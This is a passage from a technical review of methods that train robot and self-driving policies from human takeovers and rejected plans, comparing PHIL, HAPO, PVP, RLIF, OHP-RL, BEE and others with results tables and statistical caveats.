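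Cai and colleagues give no standard deviations for these ablations. In the main test with the same simulated expert, the trained policies had standard deviations of 4 to 15 percentage points. The differences among the versions scoring 32 to 45 percent may therefore be noise, but the gap between those versions and the full method is too large to be noise.

The table doesn't include L = 0, which would keep the preference term but apply it only to states the car actually visited. That result would show how much of the improvement comes from copying preferences to predicted states and how much comes from simply contrasting the two actions. The increase in success from L = 2 to L = 4 suggests that copying contributes.

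### When the person is late or wrong

Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always knows the best action and carries it out accurately, although their project page describes PPL as robust to imperfect experts. The simulated experts failed some of their own drives and tasks, but they always took over according to a fixed rule and were never distracted.

Real drivers are less reliable. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in three Chinese cities, and they note that drivers may step in too late or when the car's plan was reasonable. The researchers tried shifting the recorded corrections earlier, which also applies each correction in a state where nobody made it. Some of the shifted paths left the drivable area. The researchers therefore trained on a shifted path only if a learned scoring model rated it clearly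 above the recorded path and above alternatives based on the car's own plans.

In scenes reconstructed from real drives, this selective approach raised the success rate from 70.9 to 81.6 percent, compared with 75.3 percent for imitating the recorded drives directly. PPL has no such filter, but fewer of its copies should be badly wrong, because it copies a correction over less than half a second, whereas Ren and colleagues moved theirs in half-second steps.

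Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that policies generally learn less from late takeovers than from prompt ones, because late takeovers mainly teach recovery. During data collection, some of their human supervisors were occasionally late by accident, and others saw a small mistake and waited to see whether the car would recover.

PPL's preview should help people react faster, but it updates only once a second. A hazard just beyond the end of one preview doesn't appear until the next, when it may be only a tenth of a second away. If the person then takes over late, PPL copies the preference forwards from a state that is already bad, and the earlier states where the error began get no label.

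Wang and Fitzgerald instead use a takeover to infer preferences about the states before it. In one version, they assume that the situation got steadily worse until the person stepped in, so each recorded state is preferred to the one after it. Preferences from before the takeover predicted well when people would intervene. However, these preferences compare states, and PPL's loss requires a comparison between two actions in the same state.

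### What the experiments leave open

All of PPL's tests took place in simulation, where a failed prediction does no harm. Jiang and colleagues have since used previews and preference pairs on real robots. However, they compare the policy's plan with the motion that followed and don't copy preferences to predicted states.

The experiments also include no method trained on ordinary comparisons. The eight other methods in the driving test all learn from demonstrations or takeovers. Cai and colleagues argue that learning from ordinary comparisons takes too many labels and too much practice for real-time control, but they didn't test this by having people compare clips of the same car. The increase from 42 to 81 percent shows that the car learns more from takeovers when training uses the rejected action as well as the person's, but not how many comparisons it would have needed to learn as much.

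## Pairing a robot's rejected plan with the person's correction

Many robot policies predict a short sequence of future actions, called an *action chunk*, then carry out the first part and predict again. Because a chunk is a plan, a person can inspect it before the robot moves, and a computer can later compare it with what the person did instead. Jiang and colleagues based their method, Proactive Human-in-the-Loop (PHIL), on this idea.

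### Correcting before or after the mistake

In *reactive correction*, a person watches the robot move and takes over when something goes wrong or seems about to. In *proactive correction*, the person takes over after seeing a preview of the planned motion. PHIL shows the preview in a headset that overlays the plan on the real workspace. Two coloured lines trace the planned paths of the gripper's tips, so the person can see where the gripper will go, how it will turn and whether it will be open. The person holds a trigger to take control and releases it to give control back to the robot.

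In one task, the robot has to put a carrot in a pot. If the preview shows the arm heading for the pot without the carrot, the person can take over before that happens. Without a preview, the person would notice the mistake only once the arm was on its way, and would first have to bring it back. The recording would then include this recovery, which the policy may later repeat when nothing has gone wrong.

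Jiang and colleagues counted these unnecessary recoveries in policies trained to imitate the corrections. Over 120 successful runs for each kind of correction, there were 214 after reactive correction and 21 after proactive correction. Corrections made up a similar share of the training data in both cases, so the difference probably comes from what the corrections contained. The reactive count also fell with more demonstrations, from 92 with the fewest to 48 with the most.

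### Five pairs from a three-second takeover

The robot carries out 20 actions a second, and each plan contains 30 actions. The policy makes a new plan every 10 steps and discards the unused part of the old one. It keeps making plans on this schedule during a takeover.

Suppose a takeover lasts three seconds, or 60 steps, and starts just as the policy makes a plan. The policy then makes six plans before the person lets go. The person lets go when the latest plan looks acceptable, so PHIL leaves that plan out. It pairs each of the other five with the 30 actions the robot carried out from the moment the policy made that plan.

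| Plan made at step | Preferred actions | Who controlled the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | steps 0–29 | the person |
| 10 | steps 10–39 | the person |
| 20 | steps 20–49 | the person |
| 30 | steps 30–59 | the person |
| 40 | steps 40–69 | the person, then the policy for the last ten steps |
| 50 | none, because the person accepted this plan | |

There are at most five pairs, because PHIL drops a pair if the run ends before all 30 actions have taken place. The five pairs also overlap, so their 150 preferred actions come from only 70 steps of motion. A takeover of half a second or less gives no pairs, since it contains at most one plan and PHIL counts that plan as accepted.

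Leaving out the accepted plan avoids some pairs in which the person and the policy agree, but the other labels are still inferences. The data usually doesn't include the plan that prompted the takeover, because the policy made it before the person took control. PHIL treats the later plans as rejected because the person kept holding the trigger, but the person may have held it for a second after the plans became acceptable.

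### A loss based on imitation error

DPO and Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) need the log-probability of each behaviour, which is hard to compute for many robot policies. A *diffusion policy* starts with random numbers and removes noise in small steps until an action chunk remains. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), finding the probability of a finished sample takes a lot of computation because it requires solving an equation for the whole denoising process. *Flow-matching* policies, which learn a velocity that carries noise towards an action, have the same problem.

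Both kinds of policy have a training error that is cheap to compute. For a diffusion policy, training adds known noise to a recorded chunk, asks the network to predict the noise and measures the squared error. Let ℓ(A, c) be this error for chunk A in situation c, which includes the camera images, the robot's joint readings and any written instruction. A low error suggests that the policy is likely to produce something like that chunk. For a correction A⁺ and a rejected plan A⁻, PHIL computes

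Δ = ℓ(A⁻, c) − ℓ(A⁺, c)

preference loss = −log logistic(βΔ)

total loss = imitation loss on the original demonstrations + λ × preference loss

If ℓ is the negative log-probability averaged over the 30 actions, the preference loss is CPO's preference term with β divided by 30. With a diffusion policy, the error stands in for this average negative log-probability.

PHIL clones the original demonstrations but not the corrections, so nothing in the loss directly keeps the error on the corrections low. The preference loss can therefore fall while the policy gets worse at producing the corrections, which is the diffusion counterpart of likelihood displacement. For example, if β is 10 and both errors start at 0.10, the preference loss falls from 0.69 to 0.08 when the error rises to 0.15 on the correction and 0.40 on the rejected plan.

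Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, observed this problem in an image generator trained on preference pairs. The errors on the preferred and rejected images both rose while the gap between them widened. Their remedy limits the influence of the rejected image. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two errors, and κ the weight on the rejected one. A small training step of size η changes the preferred image's error by about

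−η(‖g⁺‖² − κ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the error doesn't rise as long as κ is at most ‖g⁺‖² / ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩. If they point in opposing directions, any positive κ is safe. A limit like this, which PHIL's loss lacks, could be useful for takeovers, where the plan and the correction start from the same state and are often similar. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) also added a measure to stabilise DPO when they trained robot diffusion policies with it as a comparison method.

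### Results on real robots

Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and putting a lemon in a drawer. They used X-VLA, a large pretrained policy that takes images and written instructions, and a diffusion policy trained from scratch on 3 to 30 demonstrations. For each condition, they recorded five reactive and five proactive correction episodes with the base policy frozen, then tested each trained policy 25 times.

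| Method | Corrections | Diffusion policy, average success | X-VLA, average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | none | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| HG-DAgger | reactive | 44.0% | 57.8% |
| Residual policy | reactive | 51.0% | not tested |
| PHIL | proactive | 70.3% | 76.9% |

PHIL's average is 26 points higher than HG-DAgger's with the diffusion policy and 19 points higher with X-VLA. Each average covers 300 test runs for the diffusion policy and 225 for X-VLA, so chance in the test runs would account for no more than about 9 points of the difference. With X-VLA, PHIL's lead is 24 points on the towel and 27 on the lemon, but only 7 on the carrot.

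This comparison changes both the learning method and the type of correction, because HG-DAgger cloned reactive corrections while PHIL learned preferences from proactive ones. HG-DAgger also wasn't the strongest alternative for the diffusion policy, where the residual policy learned from the same reactive corrections and did 7 points better on average. The residual policy predicts the difference between a rejected plan and its correction, then adds it to the base policy's output, so there is more than one way to use a rejected plan.

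### Separating the preview from the pairs

To separate the effects of the two changes, Jiang and colleagues trained the diffusion policy with each combination of data and method. They used the fewest demonstrations, three for the banana task and ten for each of the others. The *mixed* data combined two proactive episodes with three reactive ones.

| Training method | Corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
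|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | none | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
| Cloning (HG-DAgger) | reactive | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Cloning (HG-DAgger) | proactive | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Cloning (HG-DAgger) | mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| Preference (PHIL) | reactive | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| Preference (PHIL) | proactive | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
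| Preference (PHIL) | mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

The preview made little difference to how often cloned policies succeeded. Success stayed at 56 percent on the banana, fell from 48 to 40 percent on the towel, and rose from 24 to 28 percent on the carrot and from 20 to 36 percent on the lemon. Policies cloned from proactive corrections made far fewer unnecessary recoveries, but they weren't reliably more successful.

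The value of the rejected plans is clearest with proactive data, because both methods used the same corrections. Adding the rejected plans raised success from 40 to 68 percent on the towel, 28 to 52 percent on the carrot and 36 to 40 percent on the lemon. Success on the banana stayed at 56 percent.

With 25 test runs, these figures are imprecise. The 95 percent margin for a success rate p is roughly

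1.96 √(p(1 − p)/25)

which is about 20 percentage points when p is near one half. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, gives margins of about 30 points for 10 runs and 10 points for 100, in line with this formula. The margin for a difference between two such rates is about 28 points.

| Task | Gain from adding rejected plans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0 points | −28 to 28 |
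| Towel | 28 points | 1 to 55 |
| Carrot | 24 points | −2 to 50 |
| Lemon | 4 points | −23 to 31 |
| Average of the four | 14 points | 1 to 27 |

The average gain is probably real, but it could be very small. The intervals also cover only chance variation in the test runs. Recording five new correction episodes or retraining from a different random start would add more. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a stricter protocol from the robotics group TRI, in which testers do 50 runs per task and condition on real robots without knowing which policy they are running.

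The last comparison keeps the preference method and changes the data. Switching from reactive to proactive corrections raised success on all four tasks, from 48 to 56 percent, 36 to 68, 24 to 52, and 16 to 40. The average gain is 23 points, with an interval from 10 to 36, which makes it the firmest of the three results. With reactive data, the preference method did no better than cloning on any task, so the rejected plans helped only when people had seen them.

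A plausible reason is that people didn't wear the headset during reactive correction, so they never saw the plans that PHIL recorded as rejected. While a person is backing the arm away from a mistake, the policy may already have produced a good plan, and PHIL would still label it as worse than the person's motion. Letting go of the trigger also doesn't show that the person accepted a plan, since they couldn't see it.

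### Why mixing the data may have failed

Mixing the two kinds of correction raised cloning to 52 percent on average, better than either kind alone on every task, but lowered the preference method to 12 percent, below the base policy. This 40-point gap is far too large to come from chance in the test runs. Cloning on mixed data also came within 2 points of PHIL's best result without using any rejected plans, and it beat that result on the lemon task, 60 percent to 40.

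In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had people first bring a robot back to a familiar position and then finish the current step, and they cloned both motions. On tasks such as hanging up a shirt, this worked better than cloning only corrections that moved the task forward. A policy that can recover gets another attempt, and if each attempt succeeds 40 percent of the time, a second one raises the chance of success to 64 percent. Cloning might therefore benefit from mixed data, with proactive episodes providing direct motions and reactive ones providing recoveries.

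The same mixture could give a preference loss conflicting training pairs. Suppose the gripper is near the drawer handle. In a proactive pair, the person may prefer moving straight to the handle, while in a reactive pair from a similar position, they may prefer backing away over moving forward. A diffusion policy can clone both motions and produce each some of the time. But the preference loss also pushes the policy away from the rejected motion in each pair, so it may suppress both. The policy can't fully satisfy conflicting pairs, so their weight in the training step stays large and the loss keeps pushing the policy away from the rejected motions.

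Results from another robot method suggest that the strength of this push matters. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also paired human and policy chunks from the same state, but used them to train a separate scoring model that steers a frozen policy. On four tasks that involved plugging in connectors, the frozen policy alone succeeded 69 percent of the time, cloning the corrections gave 84.5 percent, and PreferenceFlow gave 90.5 percent. Removing one of the two terms that restrain the steering cut success to 15 percent, and removing the other cut it to 5 percent. Weakening the steering then raised success to 81 and 74.5 percent, respectively. Reversing labels at random did much less damage, leaving success at 63.5 percent.

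PHIL's collapse may therefore come from a preference term that was too strong for the mixed data, which a smaller λ might fix. Or the model may have learned to recognise how people move instead of why they took over. Tang and colleagues suspect this happened when their scoring model compared actions across a whole chunk, a change that lowered success from 90.5 to 77 percent. PHIL's two kinds of episode may also differ in style, since people wore a headset in only one of them. Logging the errors on corrections and rejected plans separately would help show which explanation is right, and so would repeating the test while also cloning the corrections.

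### Aiming for a set of acceptable actions

A training method can also use the rejected plan without pushing the policy away from it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*, use the distance between the person's action a⁺ and the policy's action a⁻ to decide how closely the policy must copy the person. An action a is acceptable if

‖a − a⁺‖ ≤ ρ ‖a⁺ − a⁻‖

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If the policy wanted to put the gripper 10 centimetres from where the person put it, then with ρ = 0.1 any position within 1 centimetre of the person's is acceptable. If they differed by only a millimetre, the tolerance is a tenth of a millimetre and training is almost ordinary cloning. Near-identical pairs, which cause trouble for a loss with a fixed target gap, are harmless here.

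The rule applies to each action in a chunk separately. The policy generates new chunks by removing noise, but after each denoising step the method replaces any action outside its acceptable range with the person's action. The policy then imitates the resulting chunks. Generating them takes about 38 percent of the training time.

On four simulated tasks, Li and colleagues compared this method with plain cloning and with cloning plus a DPO loss for diffusion models. A program acted as the teacher, giving corrections with or without random errors.

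| Training method | Accurate corrections | Noisy corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of acceptable actions | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| Cloning | 87.8% | 71.1% |
| Cloning plus DPO | 69.1% | 62.1% |

Adding DPO made cloning worse, whereas adding PHIL's preference loss to proactive data improved on cloning. The experiments differ in many ways, but both show that having the rejected action isn't enough. Li and colleagues suggest that a comparison gives weak guidance for chunks because it ranks only two of the many chunks the policy could produce. In their results, DPO did about as well as cloning at pushing a T-shaped block with accurate corrections, but far worse when two arms had to lift an object together (52 against 93 percent).

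The advantage of sets over cloning also appeared on real robots. In the hard version of a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one, policies trained on demonstrations and corrections succeeded in 35 of 40 runs with sets and 23 of 40 with cloning. Some of this advantage may have little to do with rejected actions. When the training data contained only demonstrations, the researchers had to make up the rejected actions, but sets still succeeded in 23 of 40 runs on the medium version, compared with 18 for cloning. Allowing small departures from a person's exact movements seems to help even without real rejections.

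## Using takeovers when exact pairs are missing or the task has its own reward

Many robot logs record only the actions the robot carried out, so the rejected half of each takeover pair is missing. In other projects the task has its own reward, such as one point for a finished job, and training has to combine this reward with the takeovers.

### Labelling single actions

In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) present HAPO, a method for logs without pairs. They argue that pairs are hard to collect because a robot can't undo an action and try another from the same state. PHIL avoids this problem by logging plans the robot never carried out, but someone has to set up that logging beforehand.

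HAPO needs only the executed actions and a record of who was in control. It marks the 10 actions before each takeover as undesirable and all the others, including the person's, as desirable. KTO uses the same kind of good-or-bad label, so HAPO trains with a version of the KTO loss.

Ordinary KTO gives every desirable action the same weight, λ₊, and every undesirable action the same weight, λ₋. At the start of training, it therefore pushes equally hard towards corrections the policy would have made anyway and corrections it would never have made.

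The policies that HAPO trains divide each dimension of movement into numbered bins and predict a bin the way a language model predicts a word. The loss treats a bin next to the correct one as no better than a bin at the far end of the range, even though the neighbouring bin would move the gripper almost correctly.

HAPO therefore converts the predicted bins back into a movement and measures its distance lᵢ from the recorded action. It divides this distance by the total for the training batch and uses the result to set the weights:

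wᵢ = lᵢ / Σ lⱼ

λ₊ = 1 − exp(−b₊wᵢ)

λ₋ = exp(−b₋wᵢ)

Suppose the constants b₊ and b₋ are both 5. A desirable action that accounts for 60 percent of the batch's total distance gets a weight of 0.95, and one that accounts for 10 percent gets 0.39. Undesirable actions with the same shares get weights of 0.05 and 0.61. Training therefore concentrates on desirable actions that the policy doesn't yet produce and undesirable actions that it still produces.

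Xia and colleagues also make each batch 50 percent expert actions, 25 percent corrections and 25 percent undesirable actions, so that the rarer kinds are well represented. HAPO doesn't penalise the gripper's part of an undesirable action, since holding the gripper open or closed may have been right even if the arm moved wrongly.

### How HAPO performed

In simulation, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA, a large pretrained robot policy, on 300 demonstrations. They then collected 50 runs with takeovers for each of four tasks. The table shows success rates after training on these runs, measured over 50 tests per task.

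| Training method | Coffee | Stacking | Assembly | Square | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 44% | 46% | 44% | 28% | 40.5% |
| DAgger (cloning) | 42% | 50% | 36% | 28% | 39.0% |
| DPO, artificial rejected actions | 52% | 46% | 28% | 22% | 37.0% |
| KTO | 48% | 52% | 46% | 32% | 43.5% |
| HAPO | 60% | 54% | 46% | 32% | 48% |

The mean for KTO is the published figure, but its four rates average 44.5 percent. The 95 percent margin for a difference between two means is about 10 points, so these tests can't establish that HAPO beats KTO, or even the base policy. HAPO's whole lead over KTO comes from the coffee and stacking tasks.

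For the DPO row, Xia and colleagues created the rejected actions by adding random noise to the base policy's predictions, so the result doesn't show how DPO performs on real takeover pairs. No person had objected to these actions, and the robot might never have taken them. In Cai and colleagues' driving experiment, replacing the policy's real proposals with random actions removed the whole benefit of the preference term. A fairer test would use the policy's real proposals, reconstructed from the recorded observations.

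A second experiment suggests that the reference policy helps a robot keep skills it has already learned. Xia and colleagues changed an object's position, the background or the texture of the blocks, then trained on 20 runs with takeovers and 20 of the original demonstrations. HAPO raised average success in the changed scenes from 21.3 to 28.0 percent. In the original scenes, success after this training fell from 39.3 to 30.7 percent for the cloned policy, stayed at 39.3 percent for KTO and rose to 45.3 percent for HAPO.

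The results on a real robot are stronger. The robot had to pick up a square piece and fit it onto a stick, and the researchers tested each policy 20 times per condition. TPO, another preference method, compares stretches of behaviour chosen based on when the takeover happened.

| Training method | Original set-up | Stick moved | New tablecloth | New stick colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 65% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
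| DAgger | 65% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| TPO | 75% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| HAPO | 85% | 55% | 30% | 55% |

Across the four conditions, HAPO succeeded in 45 of 80 runs and the base policy in 25, a gap too large to be explained by chance in the test runs. HAPO also raised success from 70 to 90 percent on a hanging task and from 85 to 100 percent on a placing task. These tests didn't include plain KTO, so they don't show how much the reweighting contributed.

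### Whether the last ten actions are the bad ones

Using a fixed window means guessing when the mistake happened. At 20 actions a second, the rate of the real-robot demonstrations, a 10-action window lasts half a second, which may be little more than the person's reaction time. The mistake could then be outside the window, among the actions that HAPO marks as desirable.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. They scored the robot's actions using values from a separate policy trained to do each task well. By this measure, the robot's actions at the moment of takeover were hardly worse than its actions at other times. Instead, people took over when the robot had stalled or lost ground over the preceding steps, and a stall may have begun well before the last 10 actions.

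One version of Wang and Fitzgerald's method assumes that the situation improved up to a peak and then got worse until the person stepped in. It estimates where that peak was for each takeover instead of using a fixed window. HAPO could use such an estimate to set how many actions are marked as undesirable.

### Turning takeovers into values and penalties

Many reinforcement learning methods train a *critic* alongside the policy, which they call the *actor*. The critic is a network that estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after action a in state s. For each recorded step, training moves the estimate towards

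reward + γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action the policy would take there. Repeating this spreads value backwards from good outcomes to the actions that led to them. The earliest methods in this line had no task reward and used takeovers to train the critic instead.

One reason for developing *Proxy Value Propagation* (PVP) was that a more obvious method failed, as *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* explains. That method gives the person's actions a reward of +1 and the overridden actions −1. The car never carries out an overridden action, so there is no next state from which to compute its value. Only the rewards of +1 remain, and the policy can collect them by driving badly enough that the person stays in control. In a preliminary experiment, the policy learned nothing useful however much the person helped.

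Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, had already met a version of this problem. Their method, HACO, trains the critic to give the person's action a higher value than the policy's in the same state. By itself this could also teach the policy to seek takeovers, for instance by heading for the edge of the road. HACO therefore charges a cost at the first step of each takeover:

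cost = 1 − cosine similarity between the policy's action and the person's

If the policy proposes (0, 1), straight ahead at full acceleration, and the person chooses (0.6, −0.8), the cost is 1.8. If both steer and brake in the same proportion, the cost is zero. Li and colleagues preferred this cosine-based cost to a fixed one because people react late. By the time they take over, the policy may already be making the right correction, and a fixed cost would penalize it. But cosine similarity ignores the size of the action, so a slight touch of the brakes counts the same as an emergency stop.

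Part of HACO's loss trains the critic to rank the person's action above the policy's, but doesn't limit how far apart their values grow. PVP instead trains the critic towards +1 for the person's action and −1 for the policy's, then spreads these values to other states through the usual update with the reward left out. In MetaDrive, with a person taking over by keyboard, PVP's car completed 86 percent of its test drives after 40,000 training steps, 14,600 of which the person controlled. HACO's car completed 14 percent after the same number of steps. When PVP didn't spread the values to other states, its success rate fell to 22 percent.

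Adding the simulator's own reward didn't help PVP. With the reward, its success rate was 76 percent in MetaDrive and 47 percent in the CARLA simulator, compared with 73 percent in CARLA without it. Each version with the reward appears to have been trained only once, so the differences may be noise, but they suggest that a reward can conflict with takeovers. The researchers say the simulator may have rewarded things people didn't care about. They acknowledge that PVP assumes people always demonstrate good actions.

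*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy learns to avoid the situations that lead to takeovers, so it can end up better than the person who supervised it.

In a simulated walking task where a good policy scores 100, RLIF trained a policy that scored 103 using simulated experts who scored about 20 themselves. HG-DAgger scored 12. The experts acted badly, but their takeovers were well timed because a separate value function determined when they stepped in. When they stepped in at random, RLIF scored 19. With a human supervisor and a real robot, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres and succeeded in every test.

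Other results with real people are less favourable. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people train simulated robots with six methods, and RLIF didn't learn either of the two tasks in the time available. RLIF's simulated experts step in when an action is clearly worse than their own, but the people they recorded didn't behave that way.

Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, returns to the idea of rewarding the person's actions but removes the incentive to provoke takeovers. It uses two critics. The first learns from the task reward alone. The second adds a bonus b for each step under human control, but takes the value of the future from the first:

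Q₂(s, a) → reward + b + γQ₁(s′, a′)

The bonus therefore makes the person's action more attractive in that state without making the earlier states that led to the takeover look better. As the robot improves, takeovers become a smaller share of the data and the bonus matters less. Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but a version with a single critic got worse as the bonus grew. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 tests. A policy trained by cloning the corrections alongside reinforcement learning never completed the task.

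### Preferences next to a task reward

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines takeover pairs with a task reward by applying the preference directly to the actor. The reward is 1 when an image classifier classifies the task as complete and 0 otherwise. This reward is easy to specify but gives the robot almost no guidance at first, because random movements rarely finish a task.

OHP-RL keeps two stores of data. When the policy acts, the first store receives the state, action, reward and next state. When the person takes over, the second store receives the state, reward, next state and two actions: the preferred action a⁺, which the robot carried out, and the rejected action a⁻, which the policy proposed. The second store starts with a few successful demonstrations.

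Each training step draws equally from both stores. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only executed actions, so it never has to guess what a rejected action would have led to. The preference pairs enter through a separate loss for the actor:

preference loss = g(s) × (‖a − a⁺‖ − ‖a − a⁻‖)

Here a is the action the current policy chooses in state s, and the loss is smaller if a is closer to the person's action than to the rejected one. The *gate* g(s) is a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the preference counts in that state.

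For takeover states, the gate's training target is

target = logistic(Q(s, a⁺) − Q(s, a))

The comparison uses a fresh action from the current policy instead of the stored a⁻, because the policy may have improved since the takeover. If the critic's value is 0.8 for the person's action and 0.2 for the policy's, the target is 0.65. If the values are swapped, the target is 0.35. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings, the fully trained policies chose actions with higher estimated values than the people's corrections in the same states, which supports this design.

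The gate is meant to use the person's correction only where the critic still gives the person's action a higher value, but in practice the distinction is less sharp. With a single reward of 1 at the end, values lie between 0 and 1, apart from a bonus for varied actions. The target then stays between about 0.27 and 0.73, so even a correction that the critic gives a much lower value keeps some influence.

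A second training term pulls the gate towards zero in states where the policy acted alone. If similar states appear equally often in both stores, the gate value that best fits both terms is half the target. The preference therefore also weakens in situations the robot has begun to handle without help.

### Results with and without the reward

Mo and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that had to press a bell from above without tipping it over, push a ball whose path depended on friction, and move a sandbag that changed shape when gripped. The table shows success rates after training, without human help.

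| Method | How it uses takeovers | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | cloning, no reward | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | values, no reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP, adapted | values, with reward | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | extra data for reinforcement learning | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SiLRI | limits distance from a cloned model of the person | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | gated preference pairs, with reward | 100% | 70% | 68% |

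OHP-RL's clearest lead is on the ball, where it beat the next-best method by 24 points. On the bell it tied with two others, and on the sandbag its 2-point lead over SiLRI is negligible. HACO did poorly partly because it ignores the task reward, which all the other reinforcement learning methods here could use.

Without the reinforcement learning objective, OHP-RL's success rate on the bell task fell from 100 to 34 percent, below that of behaviour cloning. The form of the preference loss helps to explain this drop. Suppose the person's steering value is 0.3 and the rejected value is 0. The loss falls until the policy steers at 0.3, then stays at its minimum for every larger value, so 0.8 has the same loss as 0.3. The policy therefore needs another training signal to choose among these values. Cai and colleagues' driving method uses behaviour cloning for this, and OHP-RL uses the task reward.

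The evidence for the critic's part in the gate is weaker. With the gate fixed at 0.5 in every state, the robot succeeded in 76 percent of runs on the bell task, the easiest of the three. When the researchers kept the learned gate but replaced the critic's comparison with a constant target of 0.5, the robot still succeeded in 100 percent of runs, but took 3.0 seconds per run instead of 2.4. On this task, letting the gate vary between states raised the success rate, while consulting the critic only made the robot faster.

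### Deliberately coarse corrections

People sometimes know that a robot is in trouble without knowing the best way out. To mimic this, Mo and colleagues trained policies on the sandbag task with corrections that only moved the arm away from danger to a safe region, whereas the usual corrections had brought it back near the desired path.

OHP-RL was compared with SiLRI, a method from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025). SiLRI fits a model to the person's actions and limits how far the policy may move from that model. The limit varies from state to state because people are more skilled in some situations than in others.

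| Method | Usual corrections | Coarse corrections |
|---|---|---|
| SiLRI | 66% | 30% |
| OHP-RL | 68% | 52% |

SiLRI lost 36 points and OHP-RL lost 16. SiLRI probably lost more because the retreat was better than the policy's own plan but a poor action to copy. With OHP-RL, the robot can then learn from the reward how to finish the job from the safe region. During training, SiLRI's success rate stayed low for a long time, then rose sharply and fell again, while OHP-RL's improved more steadily.

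The result is suggestive, but it comes from one task. If each rate came from 50 test runs, the two losses would differ by 20 points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 26 points. Coarse corrections could also be a bigger problem in other tasks. OHP-RL still pulls the policy towards the retreat in every takeover state, and little would counteract that pull in a task so long that the robot rarely earns the reward. Mo and colleagues found that learning became harder as tasks got longer.

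### Learning which parts of a correction to trust

A person's corrections can be more consistent in some dimensions of the action than in others. For example, someone who helps a robot plug in a charger may always raise the arm by the same amount but turn the wrist differently each time. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates this consistency separately for each dimension.

BEE starts from a large pretrained policy and freezes it. A small second network, the residual policy, adds an adjustment to each action chunk that the frozen policy proposes. Whenever a person steps in, BEE stores both the proposal and the correction. It then trains a *correction model* to predict the difference between them, giving a mean and a standard deviation σᵢ for each dimension i. Adding the mean to the proposal gives a predicted correction âᵢ. The residual policy may depart from it only within a limit:

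(1/D) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ ε

D is the number of dimensions, and ε was 0.3 for the charger. Within this limit, the policy is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, with a penalty for differing from the frozen policy's proposal. If the policy violates the limit in some kind of state, a learned multiplier increases the penalty for violating it in that kind of state.

On the charging task, people's corrections varied about three times as much for the least consistent joint as for the most consistent one. Because the formula divides by the square of σᵢ, the same departure from the corrections counts about nine times as much for the most consistent joint. The policy therefore follows people closely on joints where their corrections agree and has more freedom to improve on their corrections for the other joints.

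Unlike a preference loss, BEE never pushes the policy away from the rejected proposal, and its penalty pulls the policy towards it. BEE mainly uses the proposal to make corrections predictable, since what a person changes depends on what the robot was about to do.

Zhao and colleagues gave each method 90 robot episodes for each real task and 45 for the simulated one, and tested each policy 60 times per task. RLT also learns from corrections, but stores the person's action in place of the proposal. DSRL uses no corrections and searches for better inputs to the frozen policy.

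| Task | Frozen policy | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

For the charger and cloth tasks, these figures cover only the final, delicate phase. People controlled the robot for an average of 30.5 percent of training steps with BEE and 49.0 percent with RLT. RLT reached 96.7 percent on the charger, but needed about three times as much data.

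Ablation tests of BEE support the case for logging proposals. On the snack task, using a correction model that saw the state but not the proposal did worse than training the policy directly on the raw corrections. Using a single limit for all dimensions, instead of a separate limit for each, did not change success on the charger task, where there was little room for improvement, but lowered it considerably on the snack task.

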